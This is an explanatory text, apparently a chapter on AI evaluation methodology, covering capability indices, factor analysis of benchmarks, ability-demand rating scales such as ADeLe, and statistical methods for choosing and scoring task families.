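C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 82%, and one with a capability of 1.5 scores 18%. With a slope of 6, the same models would score 95% and 5%.

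A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. This is useful because evaluators seldom run old benchmarks on new models, and old models score zero on the new benchmarks.

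Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model in its index. It sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Because all the scores are fitted together, a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

Ho and colleagues grant that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, and it fits fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. Knowing a benchmark's category, such as mathematics or coding, adds little. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

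### What the second dimension adds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis of the index's data to look for what the single number misses. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The second is only on the border of what random data would produce. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work, operating a computer and running a factory in a video game, and its largest negative weights are on tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and those with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

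The second dimension explains much less variance than the first, but it matters a lot to someone buying a travel assistant, because it separates models that are good at using a computer from equally capable models that aren't. Its direction may not last, because Epoch's analysis stops at GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 has since passed the human level on OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic also seems to have deliberately made Claude good at using a computer, so the component may reflect what each company was working on at the time more than a lasting division between abilities.

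Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which restore some of the detail that a single number hides. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160 points overall. Epoch AI chose these three domains because they are useful to readers, not because a factor analysis found them.

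### Old and new models in one table

Correlations between tests depend heavily on which models are in the table. GPT-2 scores below a current model on nearly any test, whatever the test measures, so including models from several years raises the correlations. Suppose that two tests correlate at only 0.3 among models released in the same month. If models from several years are added, and general progress contributes three times as much variance to each test as the differences within a month do, the correlation rises to (3 + 0.3)/(3 + 1), or about 0.83.

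The usual correction is to subtract the score that a model's release date predicts and analyse the rest. When Krakauer did this for the 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Release date therefore doesn't fully explain the common factor. *One Capability or Many?* points out that the correction also removes real differences between models, because newer models are better trained. The uncorrected correlations are suitable for tracking progress over a decade, but choosing between this month's models requires correlations among models of about the same age.

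### A common factor without a common ability

Even among models of the same age, a strong factor doesn't prove that one underlying ability produces the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence tests in 1916. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each test uses a random 80 of them. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though this example has no general ability.

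Differences in size and training data could make AI models' scores on different tasks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined 19 difficult language tasks on a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance, which Kearns considers largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Correcting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

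Kearns's proposed model includes size and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve. It produces two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of the one dominant factor. But a version that kept the curve and left out size produced almost the same split. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, which weakens the case that this factor was mainly size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and their general factor, so size accounted for about 29% of the variation in it.

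Companies' choices may also explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs many tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The Claude-like component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents and code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

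An evaluator can still use the factor to predict scores without knowing why the scores correlate. If large companies keep improving everything at once, models that score well on coding will continue to score well on contracts. The prediction becomes unsafe for models trained differently, such as a small model trained only on code. A designer who groups coding and contracts into one family because their scores correlate should therefore check the grouping again for unusually built models.

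### Tests that nobody has written

As with human test-takers, factor analysis can't find an ability that no test in the table measures, or one on which all the models score the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, so a table of such models would show no factor for it. If only one test covers an ability, the analyst can't tell the ability apart from the peculiarities of that test.

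A test of an unusual ability can show how much a general factor leaves out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes picture puzzles based on Raven's matrices, and scores on them had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The comparison had at most ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, which is too wide a range to confirm the separate ability that the low correlation suggests. Audio, robotics and scientific simulators are larger gaps in coverage, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* leaves open whether its two dimensions extend to them.

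The analysis is more reliable for removing tests from a list than for identifying missing ones. If two tests have ranked hundreds of varied models in nearly the same order, an evaluator can usually drop one of them. Deciding what to add requires another source, such as records of work or a threat model. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about two months, including tests of agentic work, cybersecurity and forecasting, and that seven of the latest 13 feed into the ECI. The index's definition of general capability therefore changes as people write new tests.

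## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Factor analysis derives task families from a table of scores, so the families can change whenever someone adds a model or a test. The designer can instead rate each question on several scales, such as knowledge and quantitative reasoning, before any system attempts it. A question then doesn't have to belong to a single family, and a system can fail it for more than one reason.

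### Eighteen scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a detailed version of this method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They started from Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities, kept seven broad ones that apply to text, and split some of these to get 11 scales. Metacognition, for instance, became three scales, because picking out relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking and knowing the limits of one's knowledge seemed to be different skills. They then added five scales for knowledge and two for features that make a question harder without requiring more ability.

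| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | applied sciences (including law and medicine); formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday life |
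| Other sources of difficulty | atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Volume is rated separately because a sheet of ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten answers are right, is harder than one addition but takes no more mathematical skill. Each task also gets a number for unguessability, the chance that a blind guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

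Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above, and its rubric describes every level with three example questions for each. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues aimed for questions at level *l* that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) could answer, such as one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this on the stages of education, with primary school at level 1 and postgraduate study at level 5. The proportions are only a rule of thumb, and they set the levels by judgement instead of testing people.

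### A language model as rater

People need 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. The final collection has 16,108 questions, so rating them all on 18 scales would take someone at least 2,900 hours. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them instead. For each rating, the model received a question and one rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a level.

To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. They discussed questions where their ratings differed by two or more levels, and otherwise took a majority vote. The agreement measure compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones, so 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers averaged 0.83 among themselves before discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus, both above the 0.7 that analysts usually accept.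 The measure is fairly lenient, though, because raters can score well by agreeing, for example, that most questions need no spatial reasoning.

### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues need questions that are hard mainly on that scale. At each level, they keep only questions rated no higher on any other scale. They plot the share of these that the system answers correctly, fit an S-shaped curve and read off the level at which the success rate falls to 50%. The *ability profile* consists of 18 such numbers.

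Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, based on the 3,785 questions suitable for measuring it. The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3. Unlike in factor analysis, the ability score is calculated without using other models' results.

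Ability scores are less certain at the top of the scale. The best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the data alone don't show where their success would fall to 50%. Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this point half the weight when fitting the curve. Scores above 5, which some models reached, are therefore extrapolations.

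The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The share of questions they answered correctly ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. The models differed in their relative strengths as well as their overall ability. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while reasoning models did better on logic, quantities and identifying relevant information. This is a good argument for rating knowledge and reasoning separately, even though scores on the two usually rise together. Reasoning models also did better at modelling other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

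### What existing benchmarks demand

The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them published at AI conferences in 2024. The ratings showed that many benchmarks demand abilities their makers didn't set out to test, and that many cover only a narrow range of levels of the ability they were meant to test. For example, the questions from a Chinese civil service exam are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Several benchmarks on reasoning about time, including TimeQA and TempReason, consist of questions that require similar amounts of reasoning, so they can't show the limit of a model's reasoning ability.

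The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, later published a validity score for 14 of the benchmarks. The score appears to be the number of abilities that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it either claims to measure or does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest with 40%. Nine of the 14 scored zero, including the law school admission test. A test that requires logic can still score zero, because Zhou and colleagues also expect a benchmark to have enough questions at every level of its target ability. That standard is hard to meet for an exam meant to separate applicants of similar ability.

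Zhou and colleagues' selection rules explain some of the gaps. They found few questions with high demands on verbal expression, but they had excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones because a program couldn't mark them reliably. They also left out benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored 75% or more, which removed many easy questions.

Once questions have ratings, a designer can combine questions from different benchmarks to fill such gaps, or drop near-duplicates. Zhou and colleagues cut their collection to 6,179 questions this way and got nearly the same profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales, all except atypicality and volume, to choose smaller subsets of existing benchmarks.

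### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of the 15 models, they trained a simple classifier on the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared these classifiers with similar ones that used averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a small language model trained on the full text of the questions.

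In a later version of the study, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) added a much simpler method for comparison, which used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, averaged over the models, with better models weighted more heavily. Random guessing would score 0.50, and so would using a model's average accuracy as the predictor, since it is the same for every question.

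| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, but training a classifier on existing ratings took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The ratings did clearly better on unfamiliar benchmarks, which matter most for a general-purpose system. Their predicted probabilities there were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

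This result is less impressive because the single difficulty rating scored 0.70 on new benchmarks, and the detailed ratings added 0.05. Most of the predictive power therefore came from knowing roughly how hard a question is. For o1, the strongest model, the detailed ratings scored 0.71 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the trained language model's 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for the strongest models to a lack of very hard questions, which is plausible but untested.

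### A tax question worked by hand

A freelance designer earned €48,000 last year and bought a laptop for €1,500. She asks an assistant how much income tax she owes, but doesn't mention that she also uses the laptop for games. A correct answer has to apply the tax rules, calculate the tax and point out that the deduction depends on how much she uses the laptop for work. An evaluator might rate the question 4 for applied knowledge, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 3 for the part of metacognition it tests, knowing what one doesn't know. These ratings and the two profiles below are invented.

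| | Applied knowledge | Quantitative reasoning | Knowing what one doesn't know | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of the question | 4 | 2 | 3 | |
| Ability of system A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 47% |
| Ability of system B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 72% |

The predictions use a formula from the supplement to the *Nature* version, simplified to three scales instead of 18 and without its term for guessing. For each scale, the evaluator subtracts the demand *d* from the ability *a* and converts the difference into a probability, σ(*a* − *d*), using the same S-shaped function as the Epoch Capabilities Index. System A's differences are 2, 4 and −2, which give probabilities of 88%, 98% and 12%. System B's are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which give 62%, 82% and 73%. The prediction for each system is the geometric mean of its three probabilities, which is the cube root of their product.

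System A has the higher average ability, but it will probably state a precise sum without asking about the laptop. If the designer had said that she uses the laptop only for work, the metacognitive demand might fall to 0, and the predictions would then be 86% for A and 79% for B. The better choice of system therefore depends on how completely users describe their situation, which a single score for "tax questions" would not show.

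The result also depends on how the evaluator combines the scales. With an ordinary mean, A's chance on the original question rises from 47% to 66%, because its strengths make up for its weakness. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance is 12%. When Zhou and colleagues tried versions of the formula on real results, one between the geometric and the ordinary mean ranked questions best. It scored 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the trained classifier. The geometric mean's probabilities were also off by about 21 percentage points on average, so 47% and 72% are better read as a ranking than as forecasts.

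### Matching AI systems to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to employers deciding which work to give to AI. The researchers argue that workers can't reliably predict how an unfamiliar system will perform, but do know what their own work requires. The researchers therefore measured the systems and the jobs separately on a shared set of abilities. Three of the five had also worked on ADeLe, so the study isn't independent support for the method.

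The researchers drew up their own list of 18 abilities, with more emphasis on memory, planning and handling objects. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated 19,576 benchmark questions on each ability. The two models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention with inhibitory control and for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. Many of the remaining 16 tended to be required by the same questions, so they merged them into eight groups.

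They then estimated profiles for six systems from Google and OpenAI. The profiles were similar, with strengths in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaknesses in planning, practical reasoning about actions, and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning, scoring 4.25 on the study's logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for the next best system. The levels are already dated because several of the systems were small or old when the study came out.

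The job ratings came from a questionnaire completed by 539 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, and 410 responses passed the quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their role, then designed a "robot helper" for each one by picking five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top of the activities in every field. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing procedures got the most points for nearly every activity. Employees therefore put a lot of weight on planning, one of the systems' weaker areas.

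A system's suitability for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of its abilities, with the employees' points as weights. This helps an employer decide what to try first, but it doesn't show whether a system is good enough, because the points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work needs. An accountant and a shop assistant might both give arithmetic 30 points, even though the accountant needs to be better at it. Since most activities had similar weights, the scores may rank the systems in much the same order whatever the job.

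Prunty and colleagues tested their statistical method on 20 simulated systems with known profiles and recovered the profiles well. But they generated the simulated answers with the same rules they used to analyse them, so the test shows that the method works if those rules are right. They leave checking the rules against real tasks to later work.

### How far to trust the scales

Rating tasks by ability still requires choosing a list of scales. ADeLe has no scale for planning or memory, although both were among the 14 abilities it started from. Its profile of a system therefore wouldn't show that the system can't remember yesterday's conversation, and it would measure a travel assistant's planning only indirectly, through logic and attention. Overlapping teams produced two quite different lists of 18, which suggests that neither is the natural one.

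The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers then check which ones predict success. That is a better test than a committee's judgement, and ADeLe did better on it than two alternatives. On familiar tasks, Miller and Tang's six capabilities and Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals used by teachers, both scored 0.66, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. But Zhou and colleagues also found that six of ADeLe's 19 numbers predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19 (0.74 compared with 0.75). The evidence is therefore much stronger for rating questions than for these particular scales.

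Errors by the raters seem to be a smaller problem, at least for the questions tested so far. The predictions were about as good when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the rater, and only moderately worse with a far smaller model. But raters can agree and still be wrong. In some cases the researchers and GPT-4o both gave a medical or legal question the highest level, but GPT-4o then answered it correctly.

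The most serious doubt is about the levels themselves, which describe how difficult tasks are for people. Zhou and colleagues illustrate level 4 with a classic test of understanding false beliefs, in which the correct answer is that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it. By their rule of thumb, one person in a thousand should pass this test, but most five-year-olds pass it.

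A scale can still be useful for machines if their success falls steadily as the level rises, which researchers can check for each scale. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions on which a given scale had the highest rating, success fell clearly as the level rose for 14 of the 18 scales. The relation was weak or absent for spatial reasoning, social science, everyday knowledge and modelling other minds. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable questions, but until someone writes more, an evaluator shouldn't rely on a profile's scores for those four abilities.

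The scales have no upper limit, but the questions only go up to a certain difficulty, and current models are much more capable than o1. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide everything now at level 5 or above into levels 5 to 10. By their rule of thumb, about eight people alive could answer a level-10 question, so it would be very hard to find anyone to check the ratings.

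## How finely to divide the list

The designer of a task list has to decide how many families to report, whether the list comes from demand ratings, job statistics or threat models. A travel assistant's results could appear as one score for web errands, ten scores for types of errand, or fifty for errands as specific as changing the date of a flight. Broad families can hide failures, while narrow ones contain so few test items that chance has a large effect on their scores.

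### One score, ten or fifty

Suppose the assistant completes 80% of 1,000 errands, drawn at random from a larger range. With a success rate *p* and *n* items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. Splitting the errands into ten equal families leaves 100 items in each and a margin of about 8 points. With fifty families of 20 items, the margin is about 18 points, so a family with a score of 80% could truly be anywhere from the low 60s to the high 90s. The margin shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so a margin of 2.5 points in all fifty families would take 50,000 items.

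The formula also assumes that the items are independent. This is less likely to be true in a narrow family, where many items may involve the same website or document. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated tests whose questions came in related groups. The true uncertainty was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times what the simple formula gave, depending on how large the groups were and how closely related the questions within each group were.

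But a score of 80% could also come from 95% success on 750 simple errands and 35% on 250 complicated ones. A user relying on that score would expect one in five of the complicated errands to fail, when about two in three would. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a test built with a similar contrast. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 64% of the test's 160 questions about linked tables. It got 7.5% wrong where getting from a project to its code took one lookup, and 65% wrong where it took three.

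Broad categories can hide missing tests as well as failures. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorted studies of language models under 91 subskills and found that a domain can look well covered even though most of its studies test the same subskill. Benchmark names are no more reliable as categories, because benchmarks with different names may test nearly the same thing (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

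### When two families deserve separate scores

The statistical rule is to separate families when the true differences between them are large compared with the sampling error. An evaluator can estimate the true differences because variances add up:

observed variance between family scores ≈ true variance + sampling variance

For ten families of 100 items and an average score of 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, nearly two-thirds of their variance of 25 is noise. The true standard deviation is only about 3 points, and reporting ten separate scores would mostly mislead readers. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, the true one is about 14.5, and the evaluator should report the families separately. In the example of simple and complicated errands, the gap is 60 points with a margin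 of error of about 6, so even a much smaller test would justify the split.

The rule works only if the designer chooses the division without looking at the results. Otherwise, the designer could divide 1,000 errands into the 800 that succeeded and the 200 that failed, and find an enormous difference between the two groups.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator can also estimate each family's score partly from its own items and partly from the other families. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. *PEBS* (2026), which applies it to people who rate AI responses, gives the standard formula:

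estimate = *w* × (family's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (average over all families)

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *v*)

τ² is the variance of the families' true scores, and *v* is the sampling variance of this family's score. Suppose the assistant averages 80% over all errands, the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (so τ² is 100), and the assistant completes 60% of the refund requests. In the table, *v* is based on the 80% average.

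| Refund requests in the test | *v* | *w* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 100 | 16 | 0.86 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 60% |

If the true standard deviation were only 3 points, the weight for 20 items would fall to 0.10 and the estimate would be 78%, nearly the same as if the evaluator had merged refunds with everything else. The data therefore determine how much each family's estimate relies on its own items, and this reliance grows as the family gains items.

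Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, illustrate partial pooling with a classic study of coaching for an American college entrance test. The estimated effects in eight schools ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. After partial pooling, the estimates ranged from gains of 5 to 11 points, and chance had probably inflated the original estimate of 28.

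For AI systems, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools subdomains within a domain but keeps the domains independent. The estimate for refunds would then draw on other web errands but not on contract summaries. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's general framework for such nested tests as a response to the high cost of advanced evaluations. Some data are too sparse for separate scores. In *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of models across languages, many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial each.

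Pooling can mislead when one family really is exceptional. If the assistant completes only 7 of 20 refund requests, the weight of 0.56 raises the estimate from 35% to 55%, which may hide a serious failure. For tasks where mistakes are dangerous or expensive, evaluators should publish the family's own score and number of items next to the pooled estimate, and preferably write more items.

### False alarms

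Each additional family gives the evaluator another chance to mistake noise for a weakness. If an assistant is equally good at everything and the evaluator tests each family at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 34% for eight independent tests and 64% for twenty, as Gelman and colleagues calculate. For fifty tests, it is 92%, and the evaluator should expect two or three false alarms.

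The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of fifty families is tested at 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real weaknesses harder to find. With 20 items per family, a score has to differ from 80% by about 29 points to be flagged, instead of 18. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the related Šidák correction for confidence intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items. For fifty tests, the Šidák threshold is almost the same as Bonferroni's.

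The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, for example to 10%. The evaluator sorts the *m* tests by their p-values (how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large) and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 10% × *k*/*m*. The first *k* results count as findings. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that researchers often use this less strict standard for exploratory work. It suits a developer looking for weaknesses, who can check ten apparent weaknesses with new items and lose little if one is a false alarm. Bonferroni is better when the evaluator plans to announce publicly that a competitor's model fails at something.

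Comparing several models multiplies the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction for multiple testing and three did afterwards. The questions cover 14 subjects, so comparing every pair in every subject would take 210 tests and produce about ten false alarms if the models were equally good.

Gelman and colleagues object to the premise of these corrections, because two families hardly ever have exactly equal true scores. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong. In simulations based on the eight schools, with small true differences, ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. With partial pooling, significant differences appeared in 5% of the runs, and 89% had the right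 direction. Pooling therefore provided most of the protection of a correction, but it produced far fewer findings.

No correction makes up for having too few items. Repantis and colleagues developed JANUS, a procedure that compares each candidate pattern with the differences that appear after randomly shuffling the labels, then uses held-out questions to check the patterns that pass. In simulated audits with 115 to 160 questions, error rates had to differ by roughly 36 to 47 percentage points for JANUS to find a real pattern 80% of the time. It found a difference of 10 percentage points in fewer than 4% of runs. JANUS confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out moderate differences.

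JANUS also raised more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg. In simulations of the audit with 41 candidate patterns, none of them real, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Both methods included a check on unused questions, which removed more than 60% of the false alarms under either method, so an evaluator who can take only one precaution should probably hold back some questions for this check.

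### Grouping questions by skill

The methods described so far take the families as given. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to derive them from the questions. GPT-4o solved about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and named the skill it used in each step at several levels of detail. For reading a musical clef, the names were, from general to specific, "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". Questions that shared a skill formed a group, even if they came from different benchmarks.

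The model produced 128,000 different skill names, but only 278 applied to at least 100 questions. At the finest level, nearly every skill had too few questions for a useful score, even in a collection this large. Combining the benchmarks helped by producing 51% more groups than treating each one separately.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other. Yet Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These gaps are probably due in part to chance, because they were picked from many for being large. If three equally good models each got half the answers right, with independent errors, chance alone would make the largest of 278 such gaps about 17 points in groups of 100 questions. The effect of chance should be smaller here, because models tend to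 miss the same questions and many of the groups are larger.

A test on questions that were not used to compute the skill scores is more convincing. Moayeri and colleagues sent each of these questions to the model with the best record on the skills it required, and accuracy was about 3% higher than with any single model. The skill scores therefore reflected real differences that did not show in the overall averages. All three models are now old, so the result supports the method but not these particular rankings.

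### Letting the data choose the level

Moayeri and colleagues kept every group above a fixed size. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the groups in a tree and chooses the level of the tree separately for each weakness. A language model describes the capability each question requires. A program then clusters the descriptions, much as Anthropic clusters summaries of conversations, and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions. A language model then names every group by summarising the groups below it.

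To find weaknesses, the evaluator sets an accuracy threshold, say 70%, and EvalTree searches the tree from the top down. It reports a group if accuracy is significantly below the threshold both in the group as a whole and in every direct subgroup that has enough questions to test. Otherwise, it moves down to the subgroups, stopping where groups become too small. For example, if a model does poorly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic within it, EvalTree does not report "algebra" and instead checks subgroups such as abstract algebra.

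The number of questions in a group matters as well as the score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly is significantly below 70%, because a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score that low only about 2% of the time. Answering 12 of 20 correctly gives the same score, but a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score that low 23% of the time. EvalTree would therefore report the group of 100 questions but not the group of 20.

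On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods on MATH and on real chatbot conversations. Models did worse on the weaknesses identified by EvalTree than on those identified by the other methods, as they should if the diagnosis is good. Training a small model on problems written for its weaknesses raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on problems written for mathematics in general.

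The tree also revealed a flaw in Chatbot Arena, a test in which people vote for the better of two answers. A single overall ranking would have hidden that some weak models ranked far above GPT-4 in a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

EvalTree does not correct for the number of groups it tests. Zeng and colleagues leave users to compensate by choosing a stricter threshold, but the rate of false alarms remains unknown. When they tested the reported weaknesses on separate questions, accuracy generally stayed below the threshold.

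### Two successors from 2026

*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups grading criteria instead of questions. For example, an answer about tax might have to cite the right law, apply an exception and state the final sum, and a model can fail any one of these. CRAFT gets 20,443 criteria from 1,161 questions in finance and law, so many more groups are large enough to score. It considers only groups with more than 30 criteria. But criteria for the same answer aren't independent, because a model that misreads one fact can fail several of them. Thirty criteria may therefore provide much less evidence than 30 separate questions.

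Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a single level of the tree would have been enough. They trained two small models on examples written for the weaknesses found at level 5 (the finest), at level 4, or at whichever level CRAFT chose for each weakness. The table gives average accuracy after training.

| Model and field | Level chosen by CRAFT | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, law | 50.4 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
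| Qwen3-4B, finance | 47.1 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 50.3 | 43.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 43.1 | 42.3 | 42.9 |

The flexible choice scored highest every time, and neither fixed level was consistently second. The evidence is strongest for Llama in law. An advantage of 0.2 or 1.4 points could be noise, because the same method's score for Qwen in law differed by 2.6 points between the main experiment (53.0) and this one (50.4).

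*COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that EvalTree's names for its groups are too general. Its method pairs the most similar requests, has a language model write the most specific request that both imply, and repeats this with the results until only one remains. On 256 real user requests, its descriptions averaged 22 words, compared with six for EvalTree, and fitted the requests better. When a language model judged each description against two requests from its group, the share of the description that was true of the worse-fitting request was 41.7%, compared with 22.6% for EvalTree.

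Better descriptions did not clearly lead to better predictions. A language model used each tree to write a report on a model's strengths and weaknesses, then used the report to predict scores on 64 requests. The correlation between predicted and real scores rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for one model but only from 0.19 to 0.20 for another. A tree built from 64 requests has 63 groups, and about half of them contain little more than two requests. A precise name helps a reader understand a group of two, but the group's average score is almost entirely noise.

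### How many families for which purpose

A handful of families is best for communicating results and comparing them over time. A minister or a buyer can remember ten numbers but not 300, and scores on large families have margins of error small enough to show whether this year's model is really better. The headings can stay the same while evaluators replace test items that are no longer useful. Because scores in different domains tend to rise together, a few numbers preserve much of the information about general progress, but less about particular uses. Merging families can also change which system ranks first.

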